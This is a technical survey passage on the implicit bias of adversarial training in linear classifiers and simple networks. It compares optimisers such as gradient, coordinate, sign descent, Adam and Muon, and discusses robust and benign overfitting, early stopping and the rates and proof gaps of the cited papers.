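Normalised gradient descent stops gradients from fading by dividing each one by the current loss. This multiplies the ordinary gradient by about exp(γ‖β‖₂), compared with exp(δ‖β‖₂) for an attack, and cancels the fading completely without needing to know γ. In the one-example table, normalised steps would give weights of length 10,000 after 10,000 steps, compared with 70 for the best budget shown. From the bad starting point (0, 10), normalised gradient descent reaches margin 0.9 in 22 steps.

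The preprint by Li and colleagues already noted that normalised gradient descent has a rate similar to theirs. It cited *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which studied how the step size and the tail of the loss affect the rate. Later analyses improved the rate for normalised gradient descent. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best known rates as ln n/T for normalised steps and ln n/T² with momentum, which reuses earlier gradients. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) cites nearly the same rates, with ln T/T² for accelerated methods.

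Wang and colleagues then applied normalised steps to adversarial training. They treat training as a repeated game in which one player chooses the weights, another chooses how much each example counts, and a separate player for each example chooses that example's perturbation. If every player has low regret, the robust margin quickly approaches its maximum.

The next table lists the proved gaps to the largest margin after T steps, omitting constants that depend on the data. For training with an attack, the gap is in the robust margin.

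| Steps | Attack during training | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | ln n / ln T |
| Ordinary | ℓ2, budget tuned to T | about 1/√T |
| Normalised | None | ln n / T |
| Normalised with momentum | None | ln n / T² |
| Normalised | ℓq with 1 < q ≤ 2 | ln n / T |
| Normalised with momentum | ℓq with 1 < q ≤ 2 | ln n / T² |
| Normalised with momentum | ℓq with 2 < q < ∞ | ln n / T |

For q up to 2, the rates with and without an attack match, so normalisation accounts for the speed. The theorem for normalised steps without momentum also limits the attack budget to half of what the ordinary maximum-margin separator can withstand. Under ℓ2 attacks, this limit is δ < γ/2, which excludes the budgets near γ that speed up ordinary gradient descent. Speed alone is therefore a weak reason to use adversarial training, though it may still be worthwhile for attack norms other than ℓ2, where it changes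 the limiting separator.

### ℓ∞ attacks and large steps

None of these fast rates covers ℓ∞ attacks. For general attack norms, Li and colleagues proved that with ordinary steps, one minus the cosine of the angle to the limit direction is of order ln n/ln T, so the distance to that direction shrinks only like 1/√(ln T). Tuning the budget to T is also less useful here, because changing the budget changes the limit.

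Feng and Paudice improved the ℓ∞ rate to (ln ln T)/(ln T) for any constant step size and showed that this rate cannot be improved in general. Their example has two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with δ = 1/4. The attack cancels the second feature of the first point, and the limiting direction is (1, 0). The second point keeps increasing the second weight, but by less and less, so that weight grows like ln ln T while the first grows like ln T. The ratio (ln ln T)/(ln T) is 0.19 at a million steps and 0.12 at a trillion.

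These results assume exact attacks. In a linear model, one step along the sign of the loss gradient finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. Approximate attacks matter more for deep networks. *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* studies the limiting direction in that setting.

Large steps help ordinary training more reliably than adversarial training. Without an attack, a step size proportional to T can reduce the logistic loss to about 1/T² after T steps. The loss may rise early on, but it eventually falls at every step. Feng and Paudice proved that neither property carries over to ℓ∞ attacks. For any attack budget below 2 and any large enough T, they construct a separable dataset on which the attacked loss after T steps exceeds a constant that depends only on the budget, whatever the step size.

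The dataset is the single example with one strong feature and many weak ones, here 16T⁴ weak features of size 1/(4T²). The first step raises all the weak weights together. The attack then pushes them back past zero, and they keep oscillating by an amount proportional to the step size η. After T steps, the strong feature has added at most 4ηT to the attacked score, but when η is large, the weak features together have subtracted at least ηδT²/2. A very small η keeps the oscillations small, but the strong weight then hardly grows in T steps.

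The construction needs 1.6 billion features even for T = 100. On any one dataset that stays separable under attack, the attacked loss still falls like 1/T, up to logarithms and constants that depend on the data. But it can rise along the way, and it does so at infinitely many steps if training on the constructed example continues forever.

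## How the optimiser and the parameterisation change the separator

The ℓ2 norm appears in the limit of gradient-based adversarial training because gradient descent measures the length of its steps in ℓ2. An optimiser that measures its steps in another norm can approach a different separator on the same data, under the same attack. Rewriting the weights as functions of other parameters can also change the separator, even though the model can still represent the same classifiers.

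### Steepest descent in a norm

Steepest descent in a given norm finds, among all vectors v of norm at most 1, the one that minimises ∇F·v, where F is the training loss. It then moves the weights along v. The step length is proportional to the dual norm of the gradient, or in the normalised version does not depend on the gradient at all. Three norms give familiar algorithms:

- In ℓ2, v points along −∇F. This is gradient descent.
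- In ℓ1, v changes only the weight whose derivative is largest in absolute value. This is coordinate descent.
- In ℓ∞, v changes every weight by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss. This is sign descent.

If −∇F = (3, 1), for example, gradient descent moves along (3, 1), coordinate descent along (1, 0) and sign descent along (1, 1).

Tsilivis and colleagues found the limit for all these methods in the case of infinitely small steps, which they call steepest flow. Let z_i = y_i x_i as before, and let the optimiser use the ℓr norm. For the exponential loss, any ℓq attack with a budget δ below γ, and any initial weights, the ratio

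min over i of (z_i·β − δ‖β‖_*) / ‖β‖_r

tends to its largest possible value, ρ_r. Maximising this ratio amounts to minimising ‖β‖_r subject to z_i·β ≥ 1 + δ‖β‖_* for every i. With r = 2 this is the limit that Li and colleagues found for gradient descent. For r = 1 or r = ∞ the problem can have several solutions, and then the theorem determines the margin but not the direction.

The proof follows the one for gradient descent, with distances measured in ℓr. The key inequality is now that every subgradient of F has a dual norm (dual to ℓr) of at least ρ_r F. The published proof does not justify its claim that the loss tends to zero, since it argues only that the loss keeps falling and cannot become negative. The key inequality fills this gap because it makes the loss fall at a rate of at least ρ_r²F², so the loss is at most 1/(ρ_r²t) after time t.

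The two-point example with z = (2, 1) shows how much the limits can differ. The table gives the limiting direction under ℓ∞ attacks, with its ℓ∞ margin in brackets.

| ℓ∞ budget | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) (2) | (2, 1) (1.67) | (1, 1) (1.5) |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) (2) | (3, 1) (1.75) | (1, 1) (1.5) |
| Between 1 and 2 | (1, 0) (2) | (1, 0) (2) | (1, 0) (2) |

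Coordinate descent finds the largest ℓ∞ margin at every budget. Sign descent does worst until the attack is strong enough to cancel the second feature.

### When the optimiser matches the attack

Coordinate descent does well here because its norm, ℓ1, is the dual of the attack norm. In general, if ‖β‖_r is the same as ‖β‖_*, the ratio in the theorem becomes

min over i of z_i·β / ‖β‖_* − δ.

Gradient descent matches ℓ2 attacks, coordinate descent matches ℓ∞ attacks, and sign descent matches ℓ1 attacks. In each of these pairs, the attack lowers the ratio equally for every separator, so it doesn't change which one is best. At every attack budget below γ, including zero, training approaches the largest margin in the attack norm. Adversarial and ordinary training therefore have the same limit, or at least the same limiting margin if several separators attain the largest margin.

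Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, had reached the same pairing by studying training without an attack. They define a maximally robust classifier as one that withstands the largest possible attack budget on the training data. For a linear model, this is the maximum-margin separator in the attack norm. Gunasekar and colleagues had already proved that ordinary steepest descent approaches such a separator if the data are separable, the loss is exponential, the steps are small enough and training continues indefinitely. Under these conditions, ordinary training with the matched optimiser therefore gives maximal robustness with no extra computation.

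In Faghri and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data with p > n, the matched optimiser's separator withstood the largest perturbations under each of the three attacks, and its advantage grew with p/n. They also tried adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks, which was maximally robust only when they set the budget to the largest value the data allow. They count this as a drawback because that value is usually unknown. The limits above suggest that the drawback comes from the mismatch between optimiser and attack, since a matched optimiser has the same limiting margin at every smaller budget.

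Adding a penalty κ‖β‖_* to the ordinary loss and letting κ shrink to zero also gives the matched margin. Faghri and colleagues point out that the solutions then converge to a maximally robust classifier. The penalty sets the norm, so any algorithm that minimises the penalised loss works.

### Squaring the weights

Coordinate descent is slow for large models because it updates one weight at a time. Gradient descent can acquire a similar preference for small ℓ1 norms if the model stores its weights differently. Write

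β = u₊² − u₋²,

where u₊ and u₋ are vectors with p entries each and the squares apply to each entry separately. The second vector allows negative weights. Researchers call this model a diagonal linear network. Its predictions are still linear in x, and every β remains available, but gradient descent now acts on u₊ and u₋.

Suppose training favours parameters with a small ℓ2 norm. For each feature,

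u₊² + u₋² ≥ |u₊² − u₋²| = |β_j|,

with equality when one of the two parameters is zero. The smallest value of ½(‖u₊‖₂² + ‖u₋‖₂²) that produces a given β is therefore ½‖β‖₁, so minimising the ℓ2 norm of the parameters minimises the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Tsilivis and colleagues state that the two minimisation problems have the same optimal value. The first value is in fact half the second, which does not affect the solutions.

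The motion of the weights explains this more directly. Gradient flow on the parameters changes β_j at the rate −4(u₊² + u₋²)g_j, where g_j is the derivative of the loss with respect to β_j. When a weight is large, this rate is about −4|β_j|g_j, so large weights move faster than small ones. In the two-point example without an attack, ordinary gradient descent from zero keeps the second weight at half the first. With squared parameters that all start at 0.01, the second weight is only 0.03 when the first reaches 10, and the direction tends to (1, 0).

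The starting size of the parameters matters in practice. If they start at 1 instead, the second weight is 2.9 when the first reaches 10, and it takes far longer to become negligible. If they all start at exactly zero, their gradients are zero and they never change.

Squaring the parameters does not help sign descent, which favours a small ℓ∞ norm. If no parameter exceeds c in absolute value, then no weight exceeds c², so minimising the ℓ∞ norm of the parameters also minimises that of the weights.

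Convolution also changes the bias of gradient descent. Faghri and colleagues consider a two-layer linear convolutional network, whose weight vector is the convolution of two parameter vectors. Ordinary gradient descent on this network favours weight vectors whose Fourier coefficients have a small ℓ1 norm. The resulting classifier is maximally robust to perturbations whose Fourier coefficients are each limited in size, whereas the usual attack limits the change to each pixel.

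### A gap in the proof for squared weights

The squared model's preference for a small ℓ1 norm under attack is not fully proved. The argument relies on *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, in which Lyu and Zhu studied homogeneous networks. In such a network, multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, which is c² for the squared model. Lyu and Zhu proved that the parameters of an adversarially trained homogeneous network converge in direction to a first-order stationary point, or KKT point, of the problem

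minimise ½‖u‖₂² subject to an attacked score of at least 1 on every example.

At a KKT point, no small change that respects the constraints lowers the objective to first order. The result also requires that rescaling the parameters does not change the worst perturbation. This holds here because an ℓ∞ attack depends only on the signs of the weights. Tsilivis and colleagues further assume that the loss under attack tends to zero.

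In a linear model with unsquared weights, every KKT point is a global optimum. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) explains that this guarantee disappears for deep homogeneous networks, whose constraints need not be convex. It already disappears for the squared model. For example, if z = (2, 1), there is no attack and u₋ is zero, the constraint is 2u₁² + u₂² ≥ 1. The best solution has u₁² = 1/2 and u₂ = 0, which gives β = (0.5, 0). The point u = (0, 1), which gives β = (0, 1), also satisfies the KKT conditions, because a small change in u₁ from 0 has no first-order effect on the score. But this β has twice the ℓ1 norm of the best one, and its ℓ∞ margin is 1 instead of 2.

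This second point is not a local optimum, because raising u₁ slightly allows u₂² to fall by twice as much as u₁² rises, which lowers the norm. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that the same can happen in two-layer diagonal linear networks and two-layer ReLU networks. In the two-point example, gradient flow reaches the bad point only if the first entry of u₊ starts at exactly zero, so an ordinary starting point avoids it. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, and they expect that techniques from ordinary training can be extended to prove it.

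### Which norm suits which data

A larger margin in the attack norm makes the training points safer. To compare ℓ1 and ℓ2 biases on new data, Tsilivis and colleagues bound the probability that an ℓ∞ attack causes an error on a new input. They assume that some true weights β₀ label every input correctly under every attack within the budget. Let M_∞ and M₂ be the largest ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of any training input. For separators that maximise the robust margin in the corresponding norm, the bounds are, up to a constant factor and a shared term for the confidence level,

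ℓ1 bias: ‖β₀‖₁ (M_∞ √(2 ln 2p) + δ) / √n,

ℓ2 bias: ‖β₀‖₂ (M₂ + δ√p) / √n.

In each bound, the first term in brackets is the usual one for learning from n examples, and the second is the additional term due to the attack. As in regression, the factor √p comes from the inequality ‖β‖₁ ≤ √p ‖β‖₂.

The proof requires β₀ to give every attacked example a score of at least 1, but the stated assumption only makes those scores positive. Scaling β₀ up fixes this and multiplies both bounds by the same factor, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

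The norms in these bounds depend on how many entries of β₀ and of the inputs are nonzero. The next table assumes that nonzero entries have magnitude about 1. A dense vector has about p nonzero entries and a sparse vector has k. The table omits constants and the common factor 1/√n.

| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 bias | ℓ2 bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | p√(log p) + δp | p + δp |
| Sparse | Dense | k√(log p) + δk | √(kp) + δ√(kp) |
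| Sparse | Sparse | k√(log p) + δk | k + δ√(kp) |
| Dense | Sparse | p√(log p) + δp | √(kp) + δp |

When the true weights are sparse and the inputs dense, an ℓ1 bias has a better bound than an ℓ2 bias, even without an attack. When both are sparse, which bias has the better bound depends on the attack budget. For p = 512 and k = 4, the full formulas give the ℓ2 bias the better bound up to a budget of about 0.26, and the ℓ1 bias above that.

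With dense true weights and sparse inputs, the ℓ1 bias has the worse bound even under ℓ∞ attacks. The inputs' small ℓ2 norm helps the ℓ2 bias, and the weights' large ℓ1 norm hurts the ℓ1 bias. The attack adds about the same amount to both bounds, because √p‖β₀‖₂ is about as large as ‖β₀‖₁ for dense weights. This suggests that the optimiser that matches the attack is not always best for new data, but comparing upper bounds doesn't prove it.

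### A gap of more than 20 points

Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions by comparing gradient descent, coordinate descent, and gradient descent on squared weights, using 512 features and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. For each dataset, they first ran coordinate descent without an attack to estimate γ, then trained all three methods under ℓ∞ attacks with budgets below that estimate. They measured the robust generalisation gap, the accuracy under attack on the training data minus that on new data. Training accuracy was 100% in nearly every run, so the gap is essentially the error rate on new data under attack.

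With dense weights and dense inputs, the three methods had similar gaps in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few examples, gradient descent's gap was more than 20 percentage points larger than the other two methods' gaps, although the bounds had implied roughly equal performance. When an average of only four true weights were nonzero, coordinate descent and the squared model outperformed gradient descent even without an attack, and an attack budget of γ/4 widened their lead. With dense weights and sparse inputs, gradient descent could still do better, which is consistent with the bounds.

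The difference was largest on a problem where even the true weights are not robust. With 512 dense Gaussian weights, ‖β₀‖₁ is about 18 times ‖β₀‖₂, so an ℓ∞ attack of size δ shifts the scores of β₀ by 18δ standard deviations. With 64 examples, γ is at least about 0.15. An attack with δ at a quarter of that value can already flip the true weights' label on about half of all new inputs, and the bounds assume that this never happens. The simulation shows that the choice of optimiser matters on such data, but not that the better choice gives a dependable classifier.

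Tsilivis and colleagues also stopped each run well before the limit, when the summed loss reached 0.001 or after 200,000 steps. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps, that loss guarantees only about 60% of the largest robust margin with 64 examples and 50% with 1,024. The measured differences are therefore between partly trained separators, and may be larger or smaller than those in the limit.

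Higher accuracy under attack did not always come with higher accuracy on unperturbed inputs. On the dense data with a training budget of γ/2, coordinate descent was more accurate under attack, but gradient descent was more accurate on unperturbed inputs.

### Why the methods agree at the largest budget

The advantage of coordinate descent grew between δ = 0 and δ = γ/4, then shrank again at larger budgets. The earlier argument for gradient descent explains why. For any optimiser norm, the limiting separator minimises

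‖β‖_r + (δ/ρ_r)‖β‖_*

among weights that give every unperturbed example a score of at least 1. The second term dominates as δ approaches γ, so every method approaches the maximum margin in the attack norm.

At δ = γ, the best attacked score is zero. It remains zero when divided by ‖β‖_r for any r, so any separator that attains it has the largest robust margin in every norm. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that all algorithms then return the same solution, which is true in the limit δ → γ if only one direction attains the largest attack-norm margin. But if z = (1, 1), for instance, every direction with non-negative weights attains that margin under ℓ∞ attacks. Gradient descent from zero then converges to the direction (1, 1) at every budget below γ, while coordinate descent may converge to (1, 0), depending on how it breaks ties.

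### Neural networks

Tsilivis and colleagues also compared gradient descent with sign descent on small neural networks. They used sign descent because coordinate descent was hard to run with large budgets. They trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish handwritten 2s from 7s in subsets of the MNIST dataset. Without an attack, the two methods did about equally well. Under ℓ∞ attacks with δ = 0.2, sign descent was 4.11 percentage points more accurate on new images, averaged over three runs, although both methods classified every attacked training image correctly. On convolutional networks, gradient descent did better.

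The linear theory does not explain the advantage of sign descent, which has the wrong bias for ℓ∞ attacks in a linear model. In a network, the optimiser's norm applies to the parameters of all the layers, and how this affects the network's sensitivity to its input depends on the architecture. Tsilivis and colleagues could only guess what sign descent favours in such networks. Later that year, *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) proved that steepest flow in homogeneous networks leads to KKT points of the margin problem for the optimiser's norm, but only for training without an attack.

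Most practitioners use adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved that Adam and sign descent have the same limiting margin in multiclass linear classification. They also covered spectral descent, steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, adds momentum to spectral descent. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the results for Adam and Muon to smooth homogeneous networks. They assume that the step size decays and that the parameters converge in direction, and they again prove convergence only to KKT points.

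These papers describe Adam as maximising the ℓ∞ margin, naming the margin after the norm of the weights. The same margin is an ℓ1 distance between the inputs and the boundary, because ℓ1 is dual to ℓ∞. In a linear model, Adam's bias therefore favours robustness to ℓ1 attacks, not ℓ∞ ones. *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that this bias changes with the step-size schedule. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) shows that with small batches, normalised steepest descent can still approach a nearly maximal margin if it uses momentum. All of these results concern ordinary rather than adversarial training.

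The recent evidence on adversarial training with these optimisers is experimental. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Muon and AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset under the attack used in training (ℓ∞, with a budget of 8/255), with accuracy on unperturbed images in brackets. The first three models are convolutional networks and the last two are vision transformers.

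| Model | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% (78.6%) | 39.6% (65.2%) | 43.9% (78.0%) |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1% (80.0%) | 42.5% (69.9%) | 46.7% (83.2%) |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1% (76.0%) | 42.6% (73.4%) | 46.6% (82.1%) |
| ViT-B | 31.0% (64.7%) | 12.1% (17.9%) | 30.4% (60.7%) |
| ViT-L | 34.3% (70.2%) | 12.9% (17.0%) | 31.8% (60.4%) |

Muon did best on the two larger convolutional networks, and SGD on the other three models. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, SGD classified 20% of images correctly under all three of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 16% for Muon and 2.5% for AdamW. Yan and colleagues caution that Muon may need more tuning at that scale.

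*Generalist++* (2025), which combines models trained separately on unperturbed and attacked images, also reports that Adam suits adversarial training poorly. Using Adam instead of SGD for the models trained on attacked images noticeably reduced robustness, but using it for the model trained on unperturbed images gave the best overall balance.

In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, AdamW scored low under ℓ∞ attacks, but it was also less accurate than SGD on unperturbed images with every model in the table, and it barely trained the transformers. These failures suggest a problem with optimisation rather than an effect of the norm AdamW favours, because implicit bias concerns the choice among models that all fit the training data.

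Yan and colleagues attribute Muon's stability to the limited spectral norm of each update. Combined with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, this limit bounds the spectral norm of each weight matrix at roughly one divided by the weight-decay coefficient. The product of these norms limits how sensitive the network can be to its input. With their coefficient of 0.0005, the bound is about 2,000 for every matrix, which is far too high to guarantee robustness. They describe the bound as a structural property and not a tight certificate.

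## Whether fitting perturbed data perfectly helps on new data

A robust interpolator fits its training examples under every allowed perturbation, but it may not be as robust on new inputs. The adversarial risk on new data often starts to rise while the adversarial training loss is still falling, a pattern known as robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported it in neural networks in 2020.

Label noise is one plausible reason why fitting the training data perfectly can reduce robustness. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020), networks trained on a simple image problem became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as the share of wrong labels grew. Most of these examples lay close to mislabelled training points, and stopping training early reduced the vulnerability. Hao and Zhang showed that fitting noise in regression can even make the adversarial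 risk diverge. But Donhauser and colleagues found that overfitting can make linear models less robust even when the training data contain no noise.

### Noiseless regression

Donhauser and colleagues test their models with consistent perturbations, which cannot change the true output. A perturbation Δx is consistent if ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ and Δx·β₀ = 0, where β₀ is the vector of true weights. The true weights then have zero adversarial risk, so any damage comes from the model's errors. An ordinary perturbation can move an input across the true boundary, which makes its original label wrong.

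In their regression problem, the features are independent standard Gaussians, y = x·β₀, and β₀ has length 1. Split the model's weights into a part along β₀ and a part perpendicular to it. Let a be the distance from the first part to β₀, and let b be the length of the perpendicular part. The standard risk is a² + b², which weighs the two errors equally. A consistent ℓ2 attack can exploit only the perpendicular part and shifts the prediction by up to δb, so

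R_adv = a² + (1 + δ²)b² + 2√(2/π) δb√(a² + b²).

This is why a ridge penalty can help under attack even when it can't help without an attack. The minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of β₀ onto the span of the training inputs, which makes it the closest point to β₀ in that span. Ridge solutions lie in the same span, so no positive penalty κ lowers the standard risk. Because the standard risk is flat near the projection, a small penalty raises it only in proportion to κ². The same penalty lowers b² in proportion to κ. For any positive attack budget, some positive penalty therefore lowers the adversarial risk.

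Donhauser and colleagues derived the limiting risks as n and p grow in proportion, and simulations with n = 1000 and δ = 0.4 matched them closely. The values below come from their formulas, calculated using the ridge penalty that minimises the true adversarial risk.

| p/n | Interpolator, standard risk | Interpolator, adversarial risk | Best ridge, standard risk | Best ridge, adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
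| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A model with all weights zero has a risk of 1 with or without an attack. At p = 8n, the best ridge fit barely improves on this, and beyond about p = 10n no ridge fit does. Regularisation therefore helps only slightly where the model is still useful. It helps much more when the training outputs are noisy. At p = 2n with noise of variance 0.2, the best penalty lowers the adversarial risk from 1.13 to 0.86.

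This is compatible with the earlier finding that a noiseless minimum-norm interpolator has a bounded ℓ2 norm. The interpolator is a projection of β₀, so its component perpendicular to β₀ has length at most 1/2, and a consistent attack with δ = 0.4 shifts a prediction by at most 0.2. That bound rules out divergence, but a model with slightly smaller weights can still do better.

Training against consistent perturbations would recover β₀ exactly, because only β₀ brings the adversarial loss to zero. But it would require knowing the direction of β₀ in advance, so Donhauser and colleagues study ridge regression on unperturbed data instead.

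### Classification under ℓ∞ attacks

For classification, they minimized the logistic loss on attacked inputs plus κ‖β‖₂², with an ℓ∞ attack budget of 0.1. The data had 1,000 examples and 8,000 features. The label was the sign of the first feature, so β₀ = (1, 0, …, 0). As κ goes to zero, the solution approaches the maximum robust-margin separator, which gradient descent also approaches.

Lowering the ridge penalty κ far beyond the point where the model classified all training data correctly under every attack substantially increased both the standard and the adversarial risk. Gradient descent without a penalty showed the same pattern over 500,000 steps. Ridge regularisation and early stopping therefore both achieved lower risk than the separator with the largest robust margin.

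Ordinary perturbations of size 0.1 can change the true label of about 8% of the inputs, so training on them might act like training with label noise. To check this, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the experiment with consistent perturbations, which leave the first feature unchanged. The adversarial risk was about the same, and the overfitting remained.

They also derived exact limits for both risks when the budget shrinks like 1/√p. The limits depend on an optimisation problem with a few scalar variables, which they solved numerically. In the cases they plotted, a penalty of κ = 1 beat the limit κ → 0, and simulations agreed with the predictions. They proved the formulas, but the comparison between the two estimators relies on the numerical solutions.

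The effect depends on the attack. With ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, a ridge penalty gave almost no benefit, and both risks were high. This fits the earlier result that ℓ2 attacks do not change the limiting separator.

Donhauser and colleagues saw a similar effect in networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 3s. They first removed every image that any of three networks had needed more than 100 epochs to fit, leaving data with little apparent noise. Networks whose training was stopped early were still more accurate under attack than networks trained to convergence.

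### Sparsity as a possible explanation

Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the penalty helps by making the weights sparser. If β has an ℓ2 norm of 1, its scores have a standard deviation of 1. A consistent ℓ∞ attack lowers a score by δ times the ℓ1 norm of the irrelevant weights. Weights spread evenly over 8,000 features would have an ℓ1 norm of about 89, so an attack with δ = 0.1 would lower a score by about nine standard deviations. In their simulations, the ratio of the ℓ1 to the ℓ2 norm closely tracked the adversarial risk.

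A strong penalty keeps the weights small, and for small scores the logistic loss is nearly a straight line, so training maximises the average attacked score. With a weak penalty, training maximises the lowest attacked score. The true weights do well on the average but badly on the minimum, because some training examples lie almost on the true boundary. To move those examples away from it, the model has to use irrelevant features.

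A calculation for the strong-penalty end supports this. There, the weight on feature j is proportional to the average of y_i x_ij, moved towards zero by δ. For an irrelevant feature, this average has a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or 0.032. Only about 13 of the 7,999 irrelevant features have an average above 0.1 in absolute value and so keep a nonzero weight.

The maximum robust-margin separator follows the same rule, but its average gives more weight to the hardest examples. If the uneven weighting had the same effect as using only 500 examples, the standard deviation would rise to 0.045 and about 200 irrelevant features would survive. The true number depends on how uneven the weighting is, so this example illustrates the conjecture but does not prove it.

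If the conjecture is right, anything that prevents robust interpolation might also help, even wrong labels. Donhauser and colleagues tested this by flipping a share of the training labels. While the flipped data remained robustly separable, training still reached the maximum robust-margin separator. Once enough labels were wrong to make robust interpolation impossible, the adversarial risk fell below that of the separator trained on correct labels. They do not recommend adding label noise, because a well-chosen ridge penalty always did better. Large ordinary perturbations had a similar effect with 500 features, because they also kept the attacked training loss from reaching zero.

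### Fitting wrong labels without much harm

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit its training data perfectly, including wrong labels, and still have nearly the lowest possible standard and adversarial risk.

Their data come from a mixture of two classes. The clean label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yμ + ξ. The vector μ is the signal, and ξ has independent entries with mean zero, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and a total variance of order p. A share of the labels, at most η, is then wrong, and which labels are wrong may depend on the inputs in any way. The model is trained by gradient descent from zero on the attacked exponential loss. For a large constant C, and leaving out the dependence on the allowed failure probability, the theorem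 assumes:

- a noise level η below 1/C;
- a dimension p of at least C n‖μ‖₂² and at least C n² log n;
- a signal with ‖μ‖₂² of at least C log n and at least C δ‖μ‖_*;
- a budget δ below both a fixed constant and the largest margin γ in the attack norm.

For an ℓ2 attack, the adversarial risk after enough steps is then at most about

η + exp(−C₁[(‖μ‖₂² − 4δ‖μ‖₂)/((C₂ + δ)√p) − δ]²),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and the bracket must be positive. Dropping the final δ in the bracket gives the bound on the standard risk. If ‖μ‖₂ grows like p^r with r above 1/4 and at most 1/2, the exponential term vanishes as p grows, and both bounds approach η.

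The result is weaker for attacks that can change every feature. For norms above ℓ2, the final δ is multiplied by a power of p that approaches √p as the attack norm approaches ℓ∞, so the budget has to shrink as features are added. The theorem does not cover ℓ∞, and for finite norms above ℓ2 it relies on the step-size theorem of Li and colleagues, so it inherits the gap in that proof.

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction with 50 training examples, 10% of them mislabelled, using ℓ2 attacks of size 0.1 and ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.01. The training error was zero throughout. When ‖μ‖₂ was p^0.3 or p^0.4, both risks fell steadily towards 10% as p grew. When it was p^0.2, which is too small for the theorem to apply, they fell at first and then rose.

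The wrong labels do little harm because the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another when p is much larger than n². The proof shows that no example's loss ever exceeds a constant multiple of any other's, so the mislabelled examples cannot dominate the gradient. The weights remain a sum of the y_i x_i with coefficients of similar size. Since most labels are correct, that sum is sufficiently aligned with μ.

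### Which assumptions make the difference

The near-equal coefficients also help explain why the two papers disagree. In Donhauser and colleagues' Gaussian problem, a strong ridge penalty improves the classifier by weighting the examples equally. In the mixture model, the robust interpolator already weights them almost equally, so the penalty has less to correct. The mixture also has few clean examples near the boundary between the classes, because μ grows with p. In the Gaussian problem, the boundary runs through the densest part of the data, and the examples next to it push the separator towards irrelevant features.

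The papers also use different criteria. Chen and colleagues compare the risk with the noise level η as p grows, while Donhauser and colleagues compare two estimators at a fixed ratio p/n. A classifier can approach the best possible risk in the limit and still be worse than a regularised one at every finite size.

The results for the mixture also differ from those for noisy regression because the mixture's inputs vary substantially in every direction, so memorising a wrong label takes little weight. Fitting noise through the weak directions in Hao and Zhang's setting takes more. The loss functions differ too, since a wrong prediction in classification adds a loss of at most 1, whereas the squared error has no upper limit.

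Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified transformer whose input is one patch with the class signal and several patches of Gaussian noise. They prove that adversarial training can bring the attacked training loss close to zero while the adversarial error on new data stays small. As in the mixture model, the dimension must be larger than n² and the signal strong enough. With larger attack budgets, the attention weights stay nearly uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. All the labels are correct, so the analysis covers memorising noise in the inputs but not memorising wrong labels.

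Peng and Yang's lower bound applies to every interpolator, but the extra error from interpolation in that bound comes entirely from noise. The bound therefore cannot explain the overfitting that Donhauser and colleagues found in noiseless data.

Their simulations show how much a looser fit can help when there is noise. In the earlier simulation with 80 examples and noise of standard deviation 0.71, they also modified the smoother only at the training points, to bring its errors there within a set tolerance. Without an attack, this did not change the median error. Under the attack of size 0.05, the error was 0.489 with a tolerance of 0.3 and 0.203 with a tolerance of about 0.9, compared with 0.158 for the unmodified smoother.

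### Stopping adversarial training early

Early stopping gives a looser fit without changing the objective. Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, proved guarantees for linear classifiers when labels can be wrong in any pattern. Let OPT be the lowest adversarial error that any linear classifier achieves on new data. They showed that adversarial training from zero passes through a good classifier within a bounded number of steps. Up to constants and logarithms, its adversarial error is at most

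√OPT for ℓ2 attacks, and p^(1/4)√OPT + √p OPT for ℓ∞ attacks.

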